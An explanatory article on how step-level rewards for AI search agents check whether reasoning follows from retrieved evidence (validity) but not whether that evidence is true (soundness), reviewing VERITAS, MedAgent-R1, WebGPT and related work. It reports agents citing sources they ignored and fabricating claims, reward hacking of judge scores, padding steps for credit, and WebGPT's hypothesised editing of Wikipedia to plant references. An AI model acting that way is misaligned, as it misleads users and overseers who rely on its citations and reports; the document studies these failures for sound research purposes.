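# Validity and soundness in supervising AI agents that reason from untrusted evidence

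## Valid and sound arguments, and supervision step by step

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The difference now matters in training AI agents, which are language models that search the web or call other software and draw conclusions from the results. Developers increasingly train and monitor agents by scoring each step of their work, and a common test is whether the step follows from the material the agent has retrieved. This roughly tests validity but not soundness, because the material is unverified and a step can follow from a web page that is wrong.

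### Two standards for an argument

Take a short argument about a library that does close at four on Saturdays:

- The library closes at four on Saturdays.
- Today is Saturday.
- So the library closes at four today.

On a Saturday this argument is both valid and sound. Now change one premise:

- The library closes at six on Saturdays.
- Today is Saturday.
- So the library closes at six today.

The new version is valid, like the old one, because anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. But the library does not close at six, so the conclusion is false, and a visitor who relies on it and arrives at five will find the door locked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a sillier example, in which all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. That argument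 is also valid, but its premises and conclusion are all false.

Checking an argument's validity therefore takes no knowledge of libraries or toasters, but checking its soundness takes knowledge of the subject that logic cannot provide. *Validity and Soundness*, a chapter of an open logic textbook from Open Education Alberta, says that whether protozoa are animals is a question for biology, and that soundness is entirely outside the scope of logic.

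An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who misreads the calendar and checks Sunday's hours may still get "four o'clock" by luck. We therefore can't infer good reasoning from a right answer, or a wrong answer from a bad premise. Strictly, "valid" and "sound" apply only to deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion. Much of what an agent does is looser than that, such as summarising a passage or choosing the more likely of two dates, and in practice graders accept a step if the evidence supports it well enough.

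### How an agent works, and how a score changes it

An agent works in a loop. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a question-answering agent in which the model first writes some reasoning, then writes a search query between two markers when it lacks a fact. The program around the model detects the query, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the retrieved passages into the text. The model then continues writing, and the cycle repeats until it answers or reaches a step limit. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but a live web page or the output of a calculator or database can enter in the same way. All of this material joins the agent's context, the running text from which the model produces its next word. Markers around each passage identify it as a search result but don't indicate whether it is true.

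Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn a score into behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *DeepDiver* (2025) applies it to search on the open web. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, what counts is an answer's value relative to its peers, which the algorithm expresses as an "advantage":

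advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three answers in a group of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each of the three gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the five gets about −0.77. Training makes the three more likely and the five less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model.

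An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that reads the hours of the wrong library but happens to give the right time gets full marks. Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, scores the individual steps, so the misreading can lower the agent's score even when the answer is right. The grader may be a person, but at scale it is more often a reward model (a model trained to produce scores) or a judge model (a language model prompted to grade).

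### The origin in mathematics

Researchers developed step-level supervision of language models on mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison with outcome supervision, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To get step labels, they showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step that contained a major mistake.

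The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers. Without reward models, a model trained only on whether its answers were right missed 23.5% of the problems, and a model trained to imitate human solutions missed 22.3%. The gap was larger for reasoning. When the final answer was right, the best model that learned directly from final answers still had at least one wrong step in an estimated 12.4% of problems, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both annotators see it, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. Training against such a reward model brought the rate of reasoning errors down to 5.5%.

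In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question with a stronger model, far more labels and a harder set of problems called MATH. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team trained a reward model to predict these marks and used it to choose among many candidate solutions to each problem. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, computed by multiplying the probabilities for each step. The chosen solutions were right for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained reward model picked a right solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes.

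Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage of process supervision to more precise feedback, since a step label locates a mistake while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere. They thought the near-tie in the earlier study was an effect of scale, because in their own data a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They also wrote that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

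In that setting the difference between valid and sound hardly mattered, as one problem from their labelling interface shows. The solver has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solver calls the numerator *x*, writes *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, and gets 14. A labeller has no reason to ask whether the denominator is really 7 less than 3 times the numerator, because the problem stipulates it. Beyond that, the solver relies only on rules of arithmetic and algebra, which a competent labeller can check on paper, so if every step follows, the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues even discarded problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous, where the statement had not settled what a solver should assume.

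Much later work keeps this arrangement. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or if it does not follow from the preceding context. The paper's experiments are on mathematics, where the first condition adds very little to the second, because a step that follows from true premises cannot have a false conclusion.

### When the premises come from the web

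An agent that relies on retrieved evidence can write a step that follows from its source but is false. Suppose it finds an old page with the library's former hours and writes, "The library closes at six today." A grader who checks whether the step follows from the page will pass it, but one who checks whether it is true will fail it. Someone therefore has to choose between the two tests, which wasn't necessary in the fraction example.

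Kim and colleagues had a language model label the agent's steps for training. They gave it the correct final answer for reference, but instructed it not to use its own knowledge of the world and to treat unverified claims missing from the retrieved documents as hallucinations. This rule makes sense because without it, the labelling model could accept claims just because they sound familiar, and the agent would have less reason to search. But it leaves nobody responsible for checking whether the documents are true.

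The agent has a page that lists six o'clock as closing time. To conclude that the library closes at six, it also needs the premise that the page is right. Logicians fill in everyday arguments in a similar way. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" looks invalid in form, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logicians would insist that it contains the unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried. Unlike that premise, which cannot be false, the premise that the page is right can easily be false, and a grader who takes the retrieved text as given has already accepted it. In the fraction problem, the corresponding premise would be that the problem statement is right, which is true by stipulation.

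Step-level grading is also harder for agents because a step such as a search query, unlike a line of algebra, is not true or false, only more or less useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of an individual agent action is not clear-cut, so reward models have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. When developers have reliable answers to their training questions, this makes the reward depend partly on whether the agent's answer is true. An agent that trusts the old page gets the closing time wrong, and its steps may lose credit. However, the reward is only as reliable as the developers' answers, and it does not identify the page as the cause of the error.

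### Faithful and correct

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement between an answer and the documents behind it, from correctness, which is agreement between the answer and the facts. An answer can have both, either one alone, or neither, which gives four cases. In the invented examples below, an agent looks up the Saturday closing time of the same library, which in fact closes at four.

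| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The page lists four o'clock, and the agent answers "four". | The page is out of date and lists six o'clock, and the agent answers "six". |
| **Unfaithful** | The page is out of date and lists six o'clock, but the agent answers "four" from what it learned in training. | The page lists four o'clock, but the agent answers "five". |

Ma and colleagues found all four cases in answers to real queries from Tencent's search engine. They collected the answers to train a reward model that judges both faithfulness and correctness. One annotator compared each sentence with the documents. Another then checked the facts and could search the web and consult reference works. One answer, about a seller who refuses to deliver, was faithful but incorrect. It repeated the retrieved text's claim that China's E-Commerce Law sets compensation at three to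 ten times the purchase price. The annotator judged that the amount depends on the contract or on the actual loss.

The researchers' example of an unfaithful but correct answer is that 100 grams of ham sausage contain about 212 kilocalories, a reasonable figure with no direct source. This differs from the library example in the same cell, where the agent overrules a page that is wrong, but a grader who rewards only faithfulness marks down both. The researchers argue that language models do not clearly distinguish faithfulness from correctness because they tend to treat supporting documents as always correct.

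Faithfulness is close to validity but not quite the same. In another example from the paper, the question is when the novel *1984* was written, the document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer is that Orwell wrote it in 1949. According to the paper, he wrote it in 1948. The document is true, but the inference is invalid because "published in 1949" does not entail "written in 1949". A lenient grader could easily pass the answer as faithful because the author and year fit the document. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists groundedness and validity as separate criteria, alongside coherence and utility, and allows a single step to fail several at once.

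### What papers mean by "sound reasoning"

The research literature does not carefully distinguish "valid" from "sound". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains validity as the question of whether a trace is "a sound line of reasoning". In mathematical logic, a whole system of rules is also called sound if everything it can prove is valid. When a paper on AI training promises sound reasoning, readers can infer little from the word and need to look at what the grader compared each step with.

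The two experiments in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) justify the word "sound" to different degrees. It is a fair description of the main experiment, which tests both premises and inference. In that experiment, a model analyses a chess position and recommends a move. To test the premises, a program extracts the claims in the analysis, for instance that a move captures a pawn or gives Black an 87% chance of winning, and compares them with the board and with the calculations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. To test the inference, a separate check determines whether the model recommends the move to which it gave the highest winning chance, regardless of how Stockfish rates that move.

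The other experiment uses GSM8K. Its step-level checks test whether each piece of arithmetic comes out to the stated value and whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. Passing them shows that the steps are well-formed, which is useful, but not that the argument is sound, because neither check tests whether the model took the right numbers from the problem. If the problem has four boxes of six eggs and the model writes "5 × 6 = 30, so the answer is 30", both checks pass. Only the separate reward for the right final answer catches the mistake.

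None of this undermines the main finding, which is a strong argument for checking steps. In the chess experiment, one model trained on outcomes alone picked the best move 54% of the time, but its choice agreed with its own analysis in only 31% of positions. When step checks were added, its accuracy stayed the same and the agreement rose to 98.5%. In chess, however, the position is given, an engine supplies a standard for judging claims about it, and no evidence comes from untrusted sources.

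The agent in *PRO-Step* does depend on outside text. Its reward model checks whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it, and a diagram in this paper also uses the label "sound reasoning" for steps that pass. But a step that repeats an error from one of those documents can meet both criteria.

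## How agents are rewarded for following their evidence

A validity reward scores a step on whether it follows from the retrieved material, even though that material can be wrong. Developers use it because agents rewarded only for right answers can stop using what they read. Such an agent may run a search, ignore the results, answer from its earlier training, and then cite the results in its justification anyway.

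### Right answers with invented reasons

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured this failure in a medical agent. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of medical papers. It then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations, followed by an answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers only. Its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. Its fabrication rate, however, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. This is the share of claims in the summary that either carry no citation or don't follow from the source they cite. (The name is a little harsh, since a true claim without a citation also counts.)

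One case concerns a 62-year-old man with diabetes and an earlier heart attack. The agent retrieved a guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added from memory that drugs like empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who believed the summary would overestimate this benefit almost threefold, but a reward based only on the final answer gives the attempt full marks.

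The researchers replaced the agent's search results with results for unrelated questions to find out how much it relied on its searches. The agent's accuracy fell by only 5.2 points, so it must have answered most questions from memory. The version trained only to imitate examples lost 8.4 points.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, found a milder form of the problem in models that receive documents instead of searching for them. They count a step as faithful if every claim in it is either directly supported by the documents or validly deduced from them. When they rewarded only right answers, their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 out of 100. With a second judge model, the score fell from 68.2 to 64.8. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost a point or two, while the 4-billion-parameter model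 gained slightly.

A misreading can be a real error even when the model's answer is right, because a different question may expose it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which two small reasoning models had misread a news article but still answered correctly. When asked new questions about the misread part, written by GPT-5.2, the models gave unfaithful answers 59% and 49% of the time. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers kept only the question that the model failed most often out of five for each case. They also tracked one of the models as it was trained on right answers alone. Its final answers became more faithful to the articles, but the reasoning before them became less so.

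Training on right answers does not always have this effect. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records. Rewarding correct diagnoses and proper formatting, with equal weight, also improved the models' use of evidence. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the score for agreement between reasoning and evidence rose from 45.3 to 56.4. A likely explanation is that the model has to read a patient's record to make a diagnosis, whereas it often already knows the answer to a medical exam question. Models would then be most likely to skip the evidence when they can answer well from memory.

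### Early rewards for supported answers

The idea of rewarding supported claims predates these findings. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model copied passages as references while browsing, then wrote an answer from them. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Graders preferred these answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

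The references were mainly there to help the graders, who would otherwise have had to research every claim from scratch. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. Clear instructions are also easier to write for judging support, so graders agree with each other more often and the training data are less noisy.

The researchers called references "far from a panacea". Their procedure rewarded the model for picking passages that graders would find convincing, even if those passages misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They had told demonstrators and graders to look for trustworthy sources, but trustworthiness was difficult to judge, and the model did not learn much of the nuance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. When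 asked whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

The WebGPT paper also describes a more worrying possibility, that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably make it use the trick more often. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it could not do this.

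Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented a similar system, GopherCite, in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022). As Chen and colleagues point out, both systems learned from people's overall preferences between answers. Each preference combined support from evidence, accuracy and everything else that makes an answer good, so the reward could not show which of these an answer lacked.

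### The links that VERITAS scores

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, a training method whose reward includes separate terms for reasoning that is true to the evidence the agent gathers. VERITAS builds on Search-R1, a 2025 agent whose training rewards only right answers, so comparing the two shows what the added terms change.

Search-R1 runs the usual loop of searching and reading, with markers that label each block of text as a thought, a search query, retrieved information or an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm trains the model only on the text it wrote and skips the retrieved passages.

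Xu and colleagues score three links between these blocks. In the library example, the agent thinks it needs the Saturday hours, searches for them, finds a page that lists four o'clock, concludes that the library closes at four, and answers "four".

| Link | Test | In the library example | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information to thought | Does the thought after a search take the retrieved text into account? | The agent uses the hours on the page. | 0.05 |
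| Thought to search | Does the query follow from the thought before it? | The agent searches for the hours it said it needed. | 0 |
| Thought to answer | Does the answer appear in the thought just before it? | "Four" appears in the last thought. | 0.02 |

The link from information to thought is the closest of the three to a test of validity. The researchers' definition requires the thought to be a valid synthesis, summary or deduction from what the agent has just retrieved. The judge model that applies the test has looser instructions, which are to mark 1 or 0 for whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". An agent that wrote "The page lists four o'clock, so the library closes at five" has arguably considered the page, and a judge could pass it. The score is therefore better for detecting agents that ignore their evidence than agents that reason badly from it.

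Search-R1 was also weak here. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, only 56% of its thoughts passed the test. The researchers found that a variant of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting often went straight from a page of results to its next query without commenting on the results. Search-R1 already did well on the link from thought to search, scoring 0.935 on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and the team set that link's weight to zero to speed up training.

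### A smaller model as judge

The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Using it to grade the huge number of thoughts that reinforcement learning produces would be slow and expensive, so the team used distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's judgments. They had Claude label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's work, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them, and kept 3,000 for testing.

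The small model agreed with Claude's labels in 89.9% of the test cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.797. There was little room to do better, because Claude matched only 92.0% of its own earlier labels when the researchers ran it again. One of the researchers also labelled 50 cases by hand. The small model agreed with 46 of these labels and Claude with 44. The sample is too small to show which is the better judge, but the agreement suggests that both usually apply the test as a person would, though the test is still the loose one.

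### The reward formula

With the zero-weight link left out, the full reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × information-to-thought + 0.02 × thought-to-answer

If each term runs from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 1.07 with perfect links and 1.00 with no working links. A wrong answer with perfect links earns 0.07. The two extra terms therefore can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. They mostly separate attempts whose answers are equally good.

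The timing of the extra terms also matters. In early experiments, the team applied them from the start. Faithfulness improved a lot, but accuracy fell slightly below that of Search-R1. The researchers suspected that the model was settling on reasoning that the judge scored highly before it had tried enough ways to find answers. They regarded this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. In the final version, the model trains on exact match alone for one full pass through the data. The weights of the other terms then rise steadily from zero to full strength over the next half pass and stay there.

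### What changed under VERITAS

Xu and colleagues tested the trained agents on seven sets of questions. On the three general sets, information-to-thought faithfulness rose from 0.734 for Search-R1 to 0.853 for the agent with both extra terms. Average exact match across all seven sets rose from 0.431 to 0.445, though it was highest, at 0.447, with only the information-to-thought term. Performance declined when they raised either term's weight above 0.05, and they concluded that the model was concentrating too much on faithfulness.

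The researchers infer that more faithful reasoning helps the agent find the right answer, but their detailed results make this less certain. On Natural Questions, the information-to-thought term raised faithfulness from 0.762 to 0.933, but exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.423, the largest gain, while faithfulness barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354. The variant of Search-R1 with a formatting reward reached an exact match of 0.413 on the same questions with a faithfulness of only 0.190. So the new term did not reduce accuracy at its chosen weight, but better use of evidence may not be why accuracy rose.

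The faithfulness figures also warrant some caution because the team measured them with the same 14-billion-parameter model that supplied the reward. Training pushes an agent towards whatever that model accepts, including anything it accepts by mistake, so an independent judge would have given a cleaner test.

### How strong the reward should be

VERITAS treats faithfulness almost as a tie-breaker. MedAgent-R1 makes it a condition for getting any credit for a right answer. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim in the evidence summary follows from a source that the claim cites. Every claim has to score above 0.7. If even one fails, a gate closes and the agent gets nothing for accuracy. The reward is:

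reward = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance of searches − 0.1 × share of search limit used

The accuracy term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate is 1 when open and 0 when closed. Faithfulness is the average score of the claims if they all pass, and −0.5 if any fails.

EvidenceRL instead adds 1 for a right answer, 1 for correct formatting and up to 2 for reasoning that the evidence supports. The table below shows the three systems' rewards for some simple cases. The MedAgent-R1 rewards are calculated for an agent that used half its search limit and made only relevant searches. The systems use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

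| Attempt | VERITAS | MedAgent-R1 | EvidenceRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, fully supported | 1.07 | 1.65 | 4.00 |
| Right answer, unsupported | 1.00 | −0.10 | 3.00 |
| Wrong answer, fully supported | 0.07 | 0.65 | 3.00 |

MedAgent-R1 rewards a wrong answer with good support more than a right answer without it. EvidenceRL rewards the two equally, but gives the right answer less if the evidence contradicts its reasoning. Developers may sensibly choose such a formula when a doctor has to check the reasons before acting, but it would make less sense in a quiz.

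The gate also lets the model learn from a group of attempts that all reach the correct answer. MedAgent-R1 uses GRPO, which provides no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. With the gate, supported attempts score 1.65 and unsupported ones score −0.10, so the model learns to prefer supported attempts.

Chen and colleagues found that the full reward cut fabrication to 4.7%, compared with 31.8% under outcome reward, while accuracy stayed about the same at 75.1%. With the faithfulness term but without the gate, fabrication was 12.8%. These figures are more reliable than those for VERITAS because a different model, GPT-5.5, did the final grading, and two physicians who reviewed 300 of its judgments agreed with 91.3% of them. When the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant ones, the fully trained agent lost 16.6 points of accuracy, about three times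 the loss of the agent trained on answers alone. The fully trained agent was using its evidence, so bad evidence also reduced its accuracy more.

The effect on accuracy varies. In GRACE, Pham and colleagues added a step-level faithfulness reward and got better answers from all three sizes of model. The smallest model's faithfulness also rose well above its starting level, to 74.6. In Tamo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, a grounding term with a heavy weight of 2 raised the evidence score from 56.4 to 77.0 but lowered the diagnostic score from 57.5 to 54.5. Two other models lost about 3 and 5 points. That weight is forty times the one in VERITAS, but the formulas differ too much for the comparison to show what the right weight is. The best setting probably has to be found again for each task.

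Step scores also create new ways to cheat. Nie and colleagues noticed that a model could collect rewards by writing steps that were correct but added nothing, so they penalized steps that closely repeat earlier ones. Without this penalty, the agent in the library example could earn a point each time it restated the address on the page. In MedAgent-R1, the agent could run many searches and attach a long list of citations to each claim, hoping that one would support it. The penalty for using up the search limit discourages this.

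### The case for validity rewards

The strongest practical argument for rewarding validity is still the one that Nakano and colleagues made for references, which is that a grader needs only the step and the page to check whether one supports the other. To grade the step for truth, as some later rewards are meant to do, the grader also needs to know the facts or have a reliable source for them. A validity reward can also score work on questions that have no reference answer, although the systems described above all combine it with a reward for right answers during reinforcement learning.

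Users also benefit when an agent's claims follow from the sources it cites, because they can trace any claim they doubt to its source. The source may still be wrong, but users can check it. If the agent invents its reasons, users can't check its claims this way, and its citations may make the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Some evidence suggests that the faithfulness terms also make the agents' advice safer. Chen and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 medical consultations from HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations with patients. Training on right answers raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points over imitation alone but left the safety score almost unchanged, at 51.3 out of 100. Adding the faithfulness terms raised the safety score to 64.5. A language model assigned these scores using the researchers' own rubric, so the differences between their agents are more meaningful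 than the absolute scores.

### Training on clean sources

These results come from settings where the evidence was mostly good. Xu and colleagues used Search-R1's document collection, a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and planted no false passages in it. Their training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which both draw on Wikipedia. A passage that answers one of these questions will usually agree with the answer key, and an agent that follows it then earns both the faithfulness terms and the exact-match term.

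In such training, valid reasoning is almost always sound too, because nearly all the evidence is true. Wikipedia contains mistakes, and the copy has aged, but with only an occasional bad passage among thousands of good ones, trusting every page is close to the best strategy, and the agent has little reason to learn to doubt what it reads. The higher exact-match scores therefore show that a validity reward can coexist with accuracy when the library's page lists the right hours, but they provide very little evidence about how an agent will do when it finds the old page.

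The other recent systems also worked with selected material. The medical agent searched published guidelines, approved drug information and research abstracts, and GRACE used questions whose answers can be derived from the documents supplied. WebGPT, by contrast, browsed the live web, and its developers found that it sometimes quoted unreliable sites. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward enforces consistency with the retrieved evidence but does not check whether that evidence is correct, so errors and outdated information can pass into answers that are otherwise well grounded.

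## What a reward for valid inference leaves unchecked

A validity reward can teach an agent to reason correctly from a page, but the agent may still reach a false conclusion if the page is wrong. Probability theory quantifies this risk. The reward may also increase it, because an agent can lose credit for doubting a page.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose an agent draws a conclusion from ten facts, each of which is 95% likely to be true. Even if the inference is valid, the conclusion may have a 50% chance of being false. This follows from a theorem of the philosopher Ernest Adams. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The theorem sets a limit for any valid argument:

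uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false. Ten premises that each have a 5% chance of being false therefore allow up to a 50% chance that the conclusion is false. (Adams and Levine write "deductively sound" for what most logicians call valid.)

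A lottery shows how an argument can reach the limit. If exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% certain, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together these statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Each of the 1,000 premises has an uncertainty of 0.1%, and these uncertainties add up to exactly 100%.

The limit is a worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together and any false premise makes the conclusion false. If the ten premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they all come from one page that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is 0.95.

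A perfect check of the inference changes none of these figures, because they depend only on the premises. It removes only the risk that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If that risk was 4%, the check lowers the worst case from 54% to 50%.

More evidence can reduce the risk of relying on a false premise, which further checking of the inference can't do. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, since a single wrong report could make this false. "At least 600" is much safer because it would still be true if a few reports were wrong. An agent gets similar protection from a second page that gives the library's closing time. If each page has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if one copied the other, the risk is still 5%.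 Adams and Levine treat independence as an assumption that needs its own evidence, which a validity check doesn't provide. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) makes the same point about citations, which can support an answer without being independent of one another.

### A simple model of the agent's incentives

A small model can show when a validity reward discourages an agent from doubting a page. It is an illustration, not a published result.

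The agent has found a page that answers its question, and the page is true with probability *q*. If the agent follows the page, its answer is right with probability *q* and its step gets full credit for validity. If it distrusts the page and checks elsewhere, its answer is right with probability *c*, and the judge credits the distrusting step with probability *j*. The weights on outcome and validity are *w_o* and *w_v*. The expected rewards are:

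following = *w_o* × *q* + *w_v*

distrusting = *w_o* × *c* + *w_v* × *j*

Dividing by *w_o* and rearranging shows that the agent does better by following the page when

*q* + (*w_v*/*w_o*)(1 − *j*) > *c*

Without a validity reward, the agent should check whenever checking is more reliable than the page. The middle term is the extra reward for trusting the page. It grows with the weight on validity and shrinks as the judge becomes more willing to give credit for doubt.

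Suppose the library page has a 60% chance of being right, checking gives the right closing time 90% of the time (*c* = 0.9), and the judge credits doubt half the time (*j* = 0.5). With VERITAS's weights of 0.05 and 1, the left side is 0.625, which is less than *c*, so the agent does better by checking. With equal weights, the left side is 1.1, which is more than any possible value of *c*, so the agent does better by following the page. Equal weights would favour checking only if *j* were above 0.7.

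The table shows, for the general case, how many percentage points more accurate checking must be than the page before the page is worth distrusting.

| Weights | *j* = 0 | *j* = 0.5 | *j* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity 0.05, outcome 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Validity 1, outcome 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Validity 1, outcome 0 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

The last row covers tasks with no checkable answer, such as an open-ended research report. The agent compares *w_v* with *w_v* × *j*, so following the page earns more whenever *j* is below 1, even if the page is certainly false and checking would certainly find the truth. Evaluators already score some systems this way. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, graded answers without reference answers. Its one key measure was the share of claims that a judge model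 could infer from the retrieved text. The study used this score only for evaluation, but a developer who trained on such a score alone would be in the situation the last row describes.

A small weight can still create a large incentive under GRPO, because GRPO scores attempts relative to one another. Suppose eight attempts all reach the right answer, and four of them also earn a validity bonus of 0.05. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers were right and four wrong. When a page is true, an agent that checks it and one that simply trusts it will often both be right, and the bonus then determines which behaviour training reinforces. VERITAS avoids this particular effect because Xu and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group.

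Another assumption of the model is that the reward adds a score for validity to one for correctness. In MedAgent-R1, Chen and colleagues instead withhold credit for a right answer if any claim fails the support test, which can strengthen the pressure against distrust. If we keep the 60% and 90% and leave out the terms for searching, distrusting the evidence earns more reward only if the agent's claims pass that test with a probability above about 0.82.

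### When a judge counts doubt as a fault

The judge's instructions largely determine *j*. An agent might read the page that lists six o'clock and write, "This may be out of date, so I'll check the library's own site." Xu and colleagues say the VERITAS judge flags claims that ignore the retrieved text, contradict it or have no support in it. A judge that applied this description strictly could fail the agent's step, since nothing on the page suggests that the hours have changed. Their prompt is looser than the description, so their judge would probably pass the step. A stricter judge would catch more bad inferences, but it could also penalize more justified doubts.

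This is hard to fix with better wording, because the judge has only the page and the step. An agent that rejects a true page without good reason can write the same sentence as one that rightly rejects a false page. Unless the judge has other information about the library, it must give both the same mark.

Some existing measures treat disagreement with the text as a fault. DeepEval, a tool for grading language models, defines faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the supplied text. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores of 0.893 to 0.902 for answers written with retrieved passages, and 0.978 for answers written without them. The latter scored higher because they had no text to contradict. By this definition, an agent that says the library page is wrong contradicts its evidence, even if the agent is right.

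Refusing to answer can also count as an error. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 39 models would answer a question when the accompanying passage contained the needed information and say "I don't know" when it didn't. Nearly all the models declined more often when the passage supplied a counterfactual answer, created by deliberately changing the facts, than when it supplied the original one. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, declined 45.8% of the time on the counterfactual set and 13.9% on the original set. The benchmark counts these refusals as errors. Some probably are, since edited passages can read oddly, but others may come from a model detecting a conflict between the passage and what it learned in training.

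An agent can often recover the lost credit by finding a better source. The claim that the library closes at four follows from retrieved text if the library's own site lists that time, and a judge that sees both pages can pass it. Developers can also reward the search for counter-evidence directly. *FALCA* (2026), for example, combines step rewards with a component that tries to falsify the agent's current answer. So developers can keep *j* from being low, but they have to design for that.

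### Training models to follow false text

Some training deliberately rewards a model for following false text. The usual method is to take a true passage, change a fact, and treat the altered fact as the right answer. *COFFEQA* (2026) has a language model rewrite each passage as little as possible so that the passage clearly supports a different answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 examples made by replacing names with others of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. In the library example, the passage would change from four o'clock to six, and the model would have to answer "six".

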